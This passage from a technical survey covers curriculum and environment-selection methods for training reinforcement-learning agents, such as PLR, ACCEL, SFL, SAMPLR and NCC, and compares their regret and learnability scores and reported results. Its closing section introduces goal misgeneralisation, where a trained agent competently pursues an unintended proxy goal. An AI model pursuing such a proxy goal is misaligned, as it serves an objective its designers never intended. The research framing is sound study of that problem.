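PLR has no antagonist, so it estimates regret from the agent's own value network, which predicts the return the agent will get from its current situation. The two usual estimates are positive value loss (PVL) and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC):

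$$\text{PVL}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max(A_t,0),\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

$$\text{MaxMC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max}-V(o_t)\big)$$

Here T is the length of the episode, V(o_t) is the return predicted after observation o_t, and R_max is the agent's highest return so far on the level. The surprise at step t is δ_t = r_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t), the reward plus the change in the prediction. A_t adds up the surprises from step t to the end of the episode, and λ sets how much the later ones count. PVL counts only the steps after which the return was higher than predicted. MaxMC measures how far the predictions fall below the agent's highest return.

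Both estimates depend strongly on the network's predictions, as a simple case shows. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, there is no discounting, λ is 1, and the network predicts the same value v throughout an episode. From any moment on, the surprises add up to 1 − v if the agent succeeds and to −v if it fails. For an agent with success rate p, PVL therefore averages p(1 − v), and MaxMC is 1 − v on any level the agent has solved at least once.

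If the agent's predictions are accurate, v equals p. MaxMC then equals 1 − p, which is the true regret on a solvable level, and PVL equals p(1 − p), which is the learnability. But an agent that sees only a small patch of its surroundings may not be able to tell easy levels from hard ones, and may predict, say, 0.8 on every level.

| Success rate p | MaxMC, accurate predictions (true regret) | PVL, accurate predictions (learnability) | MaxMC, v = 0.8 everywhere | PVL, v = 0.8 everywhere |
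|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | **0.98** | 0.0196 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.25** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.2 | **0.196** |

When the prediction is the same everywhere, MaxMC gives these levels the same score, and PVL gives the highest score to the one the agent has nearly mastered.

### ACCEL

ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) adds the random edits described earlier to robust PLR. It first fills part of the buffer with simple levels, such as empty rooms. After replaying a level, it edits that level, runs the agent on the new version without training, and stores the new version if its PVL is high enough.

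The algorithm can edit every level it has just replayed or only the easy ones, which are those with a high return and a low estimated regret. Editing the easy ones produces slightly harder versions of levels the agent has nearly mastered.

Parker-Holder and colleagues first tried ACCEL on a 7 by 7 grid where touching lava ends the episode with no reward. PLR and domain randomisation (DR) sampled levels with up to 20 lava tiles, while ACCEL started from empty rooms. ACCEL's levels soon contained more lava than those of the other methods, and after 1,000 updates its agents did best on the test levels. The empty start may partly explain this result, because an agent that keeps dying in lava early in training has few successes to learn from.

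### Sampling for learnability

Sampling for learnability (SFL), from Rutherford and colleagues, doesn't estimate regret. It measures the agent's success rate directly. With its default settings, the algorithm works like this:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the current agent on each for 2,000 time steps, without training, and record its success rate p.
3. Store the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability, p(1 − p).
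4. Train for 50 updates on an equal mix of stored levels and new random ones, then start again with a new set of candidates.

Rutherford and colleagues justify the score p(1 − p) by interpreting the success rate p as the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p as how much the agent could still improve.

Because the score is symmetrical, a level that the agent fails once in fifty tries and one that it solves once in fifty tries both score 0.0196, although their regrets are 0.02 and 0.98. SFL would usually store neither, since a level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25. If the agent had only ten attempts at each level, it would fail all ten on the harder one 82% of the time, and that level would then score zero.

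Ignoring nearly mastered levels can hurt performance on the reference distribution. Suppose an agent fails 2% of the time on 99% of the levels in that distribution and half the time on the remaining 1%. About 80% of its failures happen on levels that SFL ranks low. The random half of the training mix still includes those levels, which is a reason to keep that half in such cases.

Measuring success rates directly takes a lot of simulation. In Minigrid, SFL tested 25,000 levels at a time, which took 50 million simulated steps for every 6.6 million steps of training. Choosing the levels still took just 2.2 seconds of a 37.9-second cycle, because the simulator ran thousands of mazes in parallel on a graphics processor. On a slow simulator, choosing levels this way would take most of the computing time.

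All four algorithms combine chance with selection:

| Algorithm | What is random | What is adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | The generator draws each choice from probabilities it has learned | Training shifts those probabilities towards high estimated regret |
| Robust PLR | New levels | Which levels enter and stay in the buffer, and how often the agent replays them |
| ACCEL | Starting levels, and the changes made to a level | Which levels enter and stay in the buffer, and therefore which ones get edited |
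| SFL | Candidates, draws from the stored levels, and the unselected part of the training mix | Which candidates the algorithm stores |

### Which levels the scores select

Rutherford and colleagues tested the scores in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot uses laser distance readings to navigate an 11-metre-square map. They took the best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels on which its success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They then ran the agent again and compared each level's scores with its success rate.

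MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but it varied so much that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that practical regret scores track success rate instead of regret or learnability. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one agent and fairly weak correlations. Their explanation is that the agent sees too little of the map to predict returns well, which fits the calculation above.

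The contents of the buffers are stronger evidence. These figures are averages over training and over three runs:

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| SFL, all random candidates | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
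| SFL, stored levels | **0.22** | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers were hardly more learnable than the random candidates from which SFL selects. Learnability was also low among the 50 levels with the highest regret scores. PLR's mean success rate was about 0.85, and with learnability this low, the agent must have almost never solved roughly 15% of the levels and nearly always solved the rest. PLR therefore spent much of its training on levels from which the agent had little to learn.

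### The SFL experiments

Rutherford and colleagues compared the methods on Minigrid, JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with four robots, and XLand-Minigrid, a set of three million small grid tasks with different rules and goals. They measured performance on the worst levels with their CVaR protocol but published the results only as plotted curves, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

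| Task | Runs per method | CVaR on the worst levels | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | 10 | SFL ahead of DR, PLR and ACCEL over a wide range of percentages | All methods similar on average over all levels |
| JaxNav, four robots | 5 | No CVaR curve | SFL ahead on random and hand-designed maps; PLR and ACCEL no better than DR |
| Minigrid | 10 | SFL ahead of all other methods | Most methods similar on hand-designed mazes |
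| XLand-Minigrid | 5 | SFL ahead of PLR and DR | SFL also ahead on mean return |

The four-robot result is the strongest evidence against regret-based selection, since methods with a scored buffer did not beat random draws. For this task, SFL adds up the learnability of the individual robots, so a map can score highly even if one robot has no route to its goal. All methods had the same number of training updates here, but on the same type of graphics card, an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run about 18. For the single-robot task and XLand-Minigrid, Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL fewer updates to make up for its extra simulation, and it still outperformed the other methods.

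SFL's advantage also depends on how hard the levels are. In a separate test on levels with at most half the usual maximum number of obstacles, SFL was still clearly ahead in JaxNav, but all the methods performed similarly in Minigrid. Sparse mazes contain few difficulties that random sampling would miss, whereas steering a robot around even a few obstacles can be hard.

To find out how much the choice of score mattered, Rutherford and colleagues replaced MaxMC with learnability in PLR and ACCEL, which improved results. They also tried other scores in SFL, all of which were zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. One that scored all remaining levels equally did worse than learnability but still beat the regret-based methods in both JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, so a good part of SFL's gain comes from excluding levels that the agent always or never solves.

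Another alternative score, similar to true regret, ranked rarely solved levels highest. It did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but poorly in XLand-Minigrid. A developer worried about levels solved once in fifty tries could consider this score but should test it on their own task first.

This form of learnability requires every attempt to end in success or failure, and it assumes that the same actions always have the same result on a given level. If a coin toss decides the outcome, the success rate stays at one half however well the agent plays, and the level keeps the maximum learnability score.

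### When learning stalls at the regret bound

Choosing environments by regret can leave an agent badly trained even when the regret scores are accurate. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped corridors that look the same to the agent. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. The agent earns 1 for choosing the correct end and −1 for the wrong one. Its safest policy is to pick an end at random, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 on both corridors. Any policy that lowers the regret on one corridor raises it on the other.

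Suppose the level space also contains ordinary mazes, where the agent earns at most 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Regret in a maze can't exceed 0.9, but regret in the two corridors is 1, so an adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing the corridors even if the agent can't solve a single maze. Learning to solve mazes wouldn't lower the maximum regret, so the minimax-regret objective doesn't reward it.

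Learnability would not help here, because a guessing agent succeeds half the time on each corridor, so both get the maximum score of 0.25. It would help if the guess were harder, as in another of the paper's examples, where the agent has to pull the correct one of 64 levers. When the correct lever is hidden, the agent succeeds once in 64 tries and learnability is only about 0.015. Levels where the correct lever is visible would score higher as soon as the agent began to solve them more often than that.

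ReMiDi, the method of Beukman and colleagues, continues training in rounds:

1. Train against a regret-maximising adversary until the agent and the adversary settle, or for a fixed number of steps.
2. Keep the agent's behaviour unchanged in every sequence of observations and actions that could occur on the levels chosen so far.
3. Start a new adversary that can choose only levels the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones, and train the agent only in situations that are new.
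4. Repeat for the remaining levels.

In the example, the agent learns to guess in the corridors during the first round. The second round excludes both corridors, so the adversary has to choose mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that, if every round reaches equilibrium, the agent keeps its minimax-regret guarantee and its worst regret on the remaining levels never rises.

They tested this on four simulated robots. On some levels the task was to walk forward while a disturbance altered the robot's actions. Other levels required one particular action that the robot had no way of knowing, with a large reward or penalty. The table gives the mean return over ten runs on walking without disturbances:

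| Training method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Adversary that lowers return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | **257** | **321** | **193** | **344** |

The two other methods trained mainly on the guessing levels and barely taught the robots to walk. However, Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to produce the problem, and they say it has not been serious in most earlier benchmarks. A single policy can often do well on every level, and inaccurate regret estimates can accidentally lead the adversary away from levels where the policy can only guess. The robot comparison also has no DR baseline. DR would have kept drawing walking levels however high the regret on the guessing levels, so it might have avoided most of the damage.

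ReMiDi also requires knowing which sequences of observations and actions are possible on each level. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly for their tasks, but a developer with a complex simulator usually can't. A simpler precaution is to reserve a share of training for random levels and check whether the agent is still improving on the levels the adversary keeps choosing.

### Adding prediction errors and transfer between levels

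Newer methods have changed the score, the way the adversary learns, or the source of levels. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps ACCEL's buffer and edits but adds two terms to the score. The first is the average error of a network that predicts what will happen after each action, so a level scores higher if its events are hard to predict. The paper argues that PVL reflects only errors in the predicted return, whereas regret also depends on how well the agent could foresee the results of its actions.

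The second term, co-learnability, is meant to reward levels that help the agent on other levels. After training on a level, the algorithm measures how much the estimated difficulty of the next set of replayed levels has fallen. The measure is rough because every level trained on in the same cycle gets the same credit.

In Minigrid, TRACED's solve rate after 10,000 updates was 22% higher in relative terms than ACCEL's after the same number, with 6% more computing time. TRACED's result at 10,000 updates also matched or beat every other method's at 20,000, including DR's. Its 10,000 updates took 13.8 hours and DR's 20,000 took 12.4 hours, so TRACED improved on DR with similar computing time.

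The results on very large mazes are less certain. On 51-by-51 grids, TRACED solved 27% after 10,000 updates and ACCEL solved 20% after 20,000, but the reported spreads were 23 and 25 percentage points, respectively.

Cho and colleagues also removed each new term in turn. The walker's scores are mean returns, with 300 as the maximum.

| Version, after 10,000 updates | Minigrid: mean success | Walker: mean return |
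|---|---|---|
| Both terms | **0.70** | **90** |
| Without prediction error | 0.60 | 62 |
| Without co-learnability | 0.50 | 78 |

Removing co-learnability hurt performance more in the mazes, while removing the prediction error hurt it more for the walker. Each version had five runs, with standard errors of up to 0.10 in the mazes and 18 points for the walker, so these results support using both terms but don't show that either one matters more.

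### A guarantee that training converges

The guarantees for PLR and ACCEL apply only if training reaches equilibrium, and nothing ensures that it will. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, change the game to make convergence provable. Their adversary doesn't build levels. It assigns each of a fixed set of levels a probability y_i, and the two sides play for

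$$\min_{x}\max_{y}\;\sum_i y_i\,s_i(x)-\alpha\sum_i y_i\log y_i$$

where x stands for the agent's parameters and s_i is its score on level i. The second term rewards the adversary for spreading its choices, and α sets the strength of that reward. For fixed scores, the adversary's best choice makes each probability proportional to exp(s_i/α). With scores of 0.25 and 0.0196, the first level is about ten times as likely as the second if α is 0.1, but only 1.26 times as likely if α is 1. Without this term, the adversary would put everything on the level with the highest score, and a small change in the scores could move all of training to another level.

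The algorithm, called NCC, updates the agent and the adversary in small steps, though the adversary's steps are much larger than the agent's. Monette and colleagues prove that at least one version of the agent produced during training will be approximately stationary, meaning that no small change to its parameters would noticeably improve its result against the adversary's best reply. This is weaker than finding the best policy, and it doesn't guarantee that the last version is good.

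The proof requires a fixed set of levels, a suitably smooth policy, and a score that falls exactly as the agent's return rises. Regret and negative return meet the last condition, but learnability does not. The practical version of NCC also usually replaces levels during training, so the proof does not cover it.

Monette and colleagues also extend learnability to tasks without a clear success or failure. They measure how much the agent's return varies between attempts on a level, and give more weight to levels whose mean return is close to the average for the whole buffer. Without this weighting, levels where the agent did very badly could score highly just because their returns varied a lot.

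With ten runs per method, NCC outperformed earlier methods, including DR, on two of three benchmarks, Minigrid and XLand-Minigrid, though in XLand-Minigrid only when it used learnability. In Minigrid, where the researchers could calculate true regret, the regret version was clearly best on the worst levels. On the third benchmark, the complex survival game Craftax, NCC and a version of SFL with the extended score did about equally well, and both beat PLR. Developers who can calculate regret therefore have good reason to try it, but learnability is the safer choice when a value network has to estimate regret.

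### Generating the level while the agent explores

Mazes with a key and a locked door are difficult for methods that rely on random draws. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both and walk to the goal, so only a small share of the levels teach it to fetch the key. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* returns to a learned generator for such cases, with two changes.

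The first change is that the generator, DEGen, builds each part of the maze only when it comes into the agent's view. The algorithm can then reward each of the generator's choices according to what happens soon afterwards, instead of giving one reward for the finished maze. The generator also gets no credit or blame for walls the agent never saw.

The second change is a new score, maximised negative advantage (MNA), which measures how far returns fall short of the agent's predictions. Suppose the agent's predicted return starts at 0.3, rises to 0.8 when it sees the door, and then falls because it has no key and runs out of time. With λ = 1 and no discounting, PVL is zero for this episode because the return never exceeded the predictions. Measured over the whole episode, the shortfall is 0.8, the highest prediction minus the actual return of zero. MNA averages such differences over different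 starting points and lengths of time. The score is zero if the agent has never solved the level, which excludes impossible mazes but also solvable ones that the agent hasn't solved yet.

In ordinary 13 by 13 mazes, with eight runs per method, MNA improved both PLR and ACCEL, and DEGen did about as well as the replay methods. A generator that built the whole maze in advance did much worse. In mazes with keys, DEGen beat every other method, including DR, and PLR with MNA came second. SFL did poorly, possibly because the final success rate does not show which part of the task was difficult for the agent. DEGen's lead over PLR and ACCEL grew when the training mazes were 17 or 21 tiles wide.

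These comparisons gave each method the same number of agent updates, but DEGen took about four times as long to train as the replay methods, PLR and ACCEL. The final results were similar in small mazes, so replay is the better choice there. DEGen's advantage is more convincing in larger mazes with rare features, although a fair test would give the replay methods four times as many updates or let them search far more random levels.

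## Keeping ordinary performance while training on selected environments

An adversary changes how often the agent meets each kind of level, whichever score it uses. This can lower ordinary performance, either because the agent learns the wrong probabilities for facts it cannot observe or because it loses skills when training no longer includes the levels that need them.

### How selection teaches the wrong odds

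Suppose a prize lies behind either a left or a right door, and the agent cannot tell which. The prize is on the right in 1% of reference levels. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finding it on the left, 3 for finding it on the right, and 0 for choosing the wrong door. An agent that always goes left fails on every level where the prize is on the right, so an adversary keeps choosing those levels until they make up half of training.

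| Average return | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Selected levels (50% right) | 0.5 | **1.5** |
| Reference levels (1% right) | **0.99** | 0.03 |

Training now favours the right-hand door, and in deployment the agent earns 0.03 instead of 0.99. The right-hand door becomes the best choice in training once right-hand levels exceed 25% of the mixture, so more training on that mixture only strengthens the agent's preference for a door that does badly in deployment.

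Accurate regret scores do not prevent this. An agent that goes right with probability x has a regret of x on left-hand levels and 3(1 − x) on right-hand ones. The minimax-regret policy minimizes the larger of the two, so it goes right with probability 0.75 and earns only 0.27 in deployment.

The harm disappears if the agent can see where the prize is. It learns to go left on left-hand levels and right on right-hand ones, and earns 1.02 in deployment even if half its training levels were right-hand. An imperfect clue still removes most of the harm. If a sign points to the correct door 95% of the time, an agent trained on the same mixture follows the sign and earns 0.97 in deployment, compared with 0.99 for always going left.

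Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the general condition. Let τ be everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode. The value of a policy from that point on is

$$V(\pi\mid\tau)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid\tau)\,V(\pi\mid\tau,\theta),\qquad P(\theta\mid\tau)\propto P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta)$$

Selecting environments changes P(θ), the frequency of each level. If τ is compatible with only one θ, the sum has a single term and the change has no effect, as long as training includes every setting in the reference distribution. If τ is compatible with several values of θ, the agent has to rely on P(θ), and a shift in it can change the best action.

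### Correcting the odds

The simplest correction is to let the adversary choose everything except the hidden facts, and redraw those from their reference odds. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It solves the prize problem, but *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) points out that it prevents curriculum learning over the hidden facts. For example, a self-driving car that cannot see black ice would rarely practise on it.

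Reweighting episodes to match the reference distribution, as in the earlier failure estimates, has a similar drawback. In the prize example, each right-hand episode would have a weight of 0.02 and each left-hand one a weight of 1.98, so the extra right-hand episodes would have little influence.

SAMPLR, the method of Jiang and colleagues, keeps the selected levels but corrects the outcomes from which the agent learns. It is a version of robust PLR with these steps:

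1. Pick a level from the buffer and start an episode on it.
2. At each time step, combine the reference odds with what has happened so far to calculate how likely each hidden setting is.
3. Draw a hidden setting from these probabilities and load it into a second simulator, which is otherwise in the same physical state as the first.
4. Apply the agent's action in the second simulator, and train on the reward and next state that result.
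5. Continue the episode in the selected level, so that the agent still reaches the situations it produces.
6. Score the level using the results from the second simulator, and update the buffer.

In their driving task, the probability that a tile has black ice varies between tracks and averages 1/16. If 5 of the first 20 tiles are icy, the expected rate on the rest rises to 6/36, or about 17%. The second simulator resamples the unvisited tiles accordingly. The agent can therefore learn to slow down after hitting ice without learning to expect ice everywhere.

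The first experiment used a game in which the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicks open locked doors and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple was correct in 70% of levels and gave a reward of 3, while the banana was correct in 30% and gave a reward of 10. Always eating the banana is therefore best, with an average reward of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for always eating the apple.

Domain randomisation used the right odds, but its agents struggled to get through the rooms and levelled off at a return of about 1.0. Robust PLR did worse. Its share of apple levels swung back and forth, so the better choice kept changing. Robust PLR with naive grounding solved more complex layouts and learned to choose the banana. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding here, because the hidden fact affects only the final reward.

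The apple is the better choice when it is correct in more than 77% of levels, so a shift of seven percentage points was enough to harm robust PLR. When Jiang and colleagues moved the true share further from this break-even point, to 50% and 30%, the harm shrank.

In the driving task, ten agents per method trained for five million steps and were then tested on longer and more complex Formula 1 tracks. The table gives mean returns with standard errors.

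| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Robust PLR, naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference odds | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | **618 ± 6** | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | **393 ± 13** |
| 40% of tiles | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | **195 ± 11** |
| 60% of tiles | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | **−1 ± 17** |
| 80% of tiles | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | **−111 ± 7** |

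Both corrections restored ordinary performance. Choosing the ice as well made SAMPLR's agents more robust at 40% and 60% ice, where they outperformed agents trained with naive grounding and with domain randomisation by 2.4 to 3 standard errors.

Robust PLR exposed its agents to less ice than domain randomisation did. Ice-free tracks allow higher returns, so regret on them can be higher. A developer therefore cannot assume that an adversary makes rare dangers more common, and should count how often each hidden setting appears in training.

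To use SAMPLR, the designer has to know which facts are hidden, what their reference odds are and how to update those odds from the agent's history. The simulator must also be able to restart from any given state. Jiang and colleagues used exact odds and a perfect second simulator, so their results do not show how well the method works with learned approximations.

If the odds are unknown, the designer can estimate them from samples. The accuracy needed depends on the break-even point. In the prize example, any estimate below 25% leads to the correct door. In the fruit game, the true figure is 70% and the estimate must be below 77%. An estimate from 100 sampled levels would be too high about once in 15 tries.

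### Crowding out and forgetting

An agent that can observe everything it needs may still do worse on ordinary levels if it stops practising them. Li, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design*, write that PAIRED's agents forget past environments while learning new ones, and that PLR and ACCEL replay levels partly to prevent this. This is plausible, but they present it as background rather than as a measured result. Their own method scores a level by how much training on it raises the agent's return on that level, so the score does not measure whether the agent has become worse on others.

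Better evidence comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning on logic problems. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compared training on a uniform mixture of problems with training on three blocks of different difficulty, one after another. Over 21,360 test items, models trained on the uniform mixture scored 3.7 and 6.1 percentage points higher on the study's two measures of difficulty than those trained on easy-to-hard blocks, and 2.0 and 4.3 points higher than those trained on hard-to-easy blocks. Forgetting the earlier blocks would explain this result, but the order of the blocks could also affect learning in other ways.

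Selection can also move training away from the intended task. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) use mazes in which blue tiles lead to the goal. An agent can learn this rule only if its training mazes follow it, and a generator that isn't designed to follow the rule may produce mazes that break it. The researchers found that existing UED methods shifted the training distribution considerably and performed poorly on new levels from the intended distribution.

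Their remedy is to train a generative model on a starting set of reference levels, then select training levels from that set and from the similar levels the model produces. On new levels, agents trained this way earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method.

### How many random levels to keep

Mixing in a fixed share of random levels is the easiest safeguard. If a fraction m of training levels comes from the reference distribution, every kind of level keeps at least m times its usual frequency. This limits forgetting, but it may not correct the hidden odds. In the prize example, right-hand levels make up 0.50 − 0.49m of training. With equal numbers of random and selected levels, their share is 25.5%, just above the break-even point, so the agent still goes right and earns 0.03. With 52% random levels, their share drops to 24.5%, and the agent earns 0.99. A developer who tries only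 a few ratios could easily miss this jump.

Random levels directly protect old skills only if the agent trains on them, so the levels that robust PLR only scores do not have this effect. Scoring new levels is still useful because, as Monette and colleagues explain, a buffer that never changes may contain mostly irrelevant levels.

Rutherford and colleagues tried SFL with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% selected levels, and the best share depended on the environment. Higher shares worked better in JaxNav, but in Minigrid 50% was slightly better than 100%. They therefore trained on selected levels alone in both versions of JaxNav and in XLand-Minigrid. In single-robot JaxNav, this did not noticeably reduce average success over all levels.

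One likely reason is that SFL keeps testing the agent on thousands of new random levels. If the agent starts to forget a common kind of level, its success rate on those levels falls towards one half, and SFL selects them again. The sweeps used only three runs per setting in JaxNav and Minigrid and one in XLand-Minigrid, so small differences between ratios are uncertain.

Other tests favour keeping some random material:

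- *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* compared ACCEL with 10% random levels and a buffer of 10,000 against ACCEL with no random levels and a buffer of 4,000. The first version had a more varied buffer and did better on simple test levels. Because both settings changed, the gain may not come from the random levels.
- *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) mixed individual steps of stored experience instead of levels, in a task with a key and a locked door. Training began with uniform sampling and moved gradually to half uniform, half prioritised, and the agents reached a success rate of 100%. With prioritised sampling alone from the start, all five runs failed.
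- Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GACL*, draw a real reference task with a fixed probability and otherwise generate one. Success rates were 6.8% and 6.1% higher than those of earlier methods on a wheeled and a four-legged robot. The method also has a new generator and a teacher that remembers past results, so the reference tasks deserve only part of the credit.

Random levels should be new where possible. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on 200 fixed levels in each of 16 games, and favoured levels on which the agent predicted its return badly. Adding uniform sampling from the same 200 levels left training scores about the same but widened the gap between those scores and scores on new levels. A simple classifier using the agent's internal features identified which of the 200 levels the agent was on with 49% accuracy under uniform sampling alone, against 35% under prioritised sampling,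 which suggests that uniform sampling led to more memorisation.

The difficulty of the random levels matters too. Gilewicz and colleagues compared training on random terrain at full difficulty with training on random terrain whose difficulty varied evenly from flat to full. The varied terrain gave higher mean success on all five robots, both on fairly easy random levels and on held-out kinds of terrain. For the four-legged Go1, success on the fairly easy levels was 61% with varied terrain and 35% with full-difficulty terrain. If the reference levels are mostly too hard for an agent early in training, a developer should include easier versions of them in the random share.

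An equal mixture of random and selected levels is a reasonable starting point, but the developer should try 25% and 75% random levels and compare both ordinary performance and robustness.

### Revisiting old levels

Replay weighted by staleness protects levels that are already in the buffer. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, from 2026, still uses the standard formula:

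$$P_i=(1-\rho)\,\frac{h_i^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j h_j^{1/\beta}}+\rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}$$

Here h_i is 1 divided by the level's rank, β controls how strongly the choice favours high ranks, c is the current episode and C_i is the episode in which the agent last played the level. The coefficient ρ sets the weight of staleness.

With 1,000 levels and β = 1, the lowest-ranked level is replayed about once in 7,500 replays if ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.3, it is replayed about once in 2,500 replays when its age is average, and about once in 1,400 when it is twice as old as average. Each replay also updates the level's score, so a level the agent has become worse at can rise in the ranking again.

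Prioritizing stale levels cannot bring back a level that has left the buffer, and it does not make levels appear as often as they do in the reference distribution. Support for it comes more from reasoning than from tests that isolate its effect on ordinary performance, so it is best used in addition to random levels.

### Training on the worst few percent

EPOpt, mentioned earlier, uses CVaR as its training objective by training only on the worst few percent of randomly drawn cases. With α written as a fraction, the objective is

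$$\max_\pi\ \min_{q\,\le\,D/\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[V(\pi,\theta)]$$

The adversary can make a level at most 1/α times as common as it is in the reference distribution. At α = 10%, it can raise the share of right-hand levels in the prize example from 1% to at most 10%. That is below the 25% break-even point, so the agent still goes left and keeps its ordinary return of 0.99.

The value of α sets where the objective lies between the average and the worst case. Of the three invented policies compared at the start, P3 does poorly on every level and is best only when α is below about 1.1%. P2 does well on the two more common levels and is best when α is between about 1.1% and 46%. P1 has the highest average and is best when α is above 46%.

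Impossible levels limit how small α can be. If 5% of levels are impossible, they fill half of the worst 10%. Judging each level by a single episode also makes the selection noisy, because the worst few percent will include failures caused by bad luck. At α = 10%, the agent trains on only a tenth of the episodes, and the rest are used only to identify that tenth.

There is little direct evidence that CVaR training protects ordinary performance. The closest evidence comes from the softer variant of M2TD3, which did not reliably improve average return. Training for the tail may also be unnecessary. For four of the five robots that Gilewicz and colleagues studied, the methods that did best on the worst quarter of levels were also among the best on average, although none of these methods trained on CVaR.

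### What a bad mixture looks like in the curves

Training returns can hide all of these problems because the returns are measured on selected levels. In the prize example, an agent that switches from left to right raises its training return from 0.5 to 1.5 while its ordinary return falls sharply. The developer therefore also needs to plot return on a separate set of random reference levels, ideally with one curve for each common kind of level.

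The gain from selecting environments can also fade. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) favoured maths problems that a language model solved only some of the time. This almost always beat uniform sampling during the first 250 training steps, but in longer runs performance went up and down without much improvement. The paper suggests that the model may have seen too few new problems, or that its learning rate was too high. It also tracked how many problems the model still solved only sometimes, which shows when selection is running out of useful problems.

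| What the curves show | Possible cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Return rises on selected levels but falls on reference levels | Wrong odds for a hidden fact | Redraw that fact from its reference odds |
| Success falls on one kind of level, then recovers quickly with practice | Forgetting | Add random levels or increase the staleness weight |
| The selected levels and the agent's choices keep swinging | The adversary is exploiting each new choice | Fix the hidden odds |
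| Fewer levels have intermediate success, and test scores oscillate | Too little new material | Draw new levels, then check the learning rate |
| Success stays near zero from the start | Selection is too narrow or too hard | Begin with more random or easier levels |

Forgetting can also produce the first pattern. To tell whether forgetting or the odds caused it, the developer can train a copy of the agent that receives the hidden fact as an extra input. If ordinary performance recovers, the odds were the cause.

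The test set has to be large enough to show a decline. Gilewicz and colleagues tested agents on 512 random levels during training. With that many levels, one episode per level and a success rate near 80%, a drop between two checks has to be about 5 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance variation. Detecting a 1-point drop would take about 13,000 levels. A developer can run the small test often and the large one before deciding which version of the agent to keep.

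## Rare environments that reveal a wrongly learned goal

Testing on more levels from the reference distribution helps only if the fault shows up on those levels. Suppose a simulated mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and in nearly every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner scores almost as well as one that has learned to go to the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the corner-seeking mouse still navigates the maze well, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

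Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a goal the designer did not intend, known as the proxy goal. A walker that falls on ice has a different problem, which is that it lacks a skill. Training that only improves skills may make a wrong goal more harmful, since the agent then pursues it more effectively. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the mouse to compare random with adversarial training on this problem.

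### Distinguishing levels

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, so training on them never penalises a mouse for taking the shortest path to the corner.

A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen margin C. Most mazes with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing. If walls close off the corner, all behaviour is equally good for the proxy goal, including ignoring the cheese. The level is then distinguishing even though some corner-seeking mice might come across the cheese, because only one policy has to fall short.

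Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The danger is greatest when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

### What each objective permits

Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what happens when it finds any policy within a tolerance ε of the best. They prove one theorem about expected return and one about minimax regret, both for an agent that can observe which level it is on.

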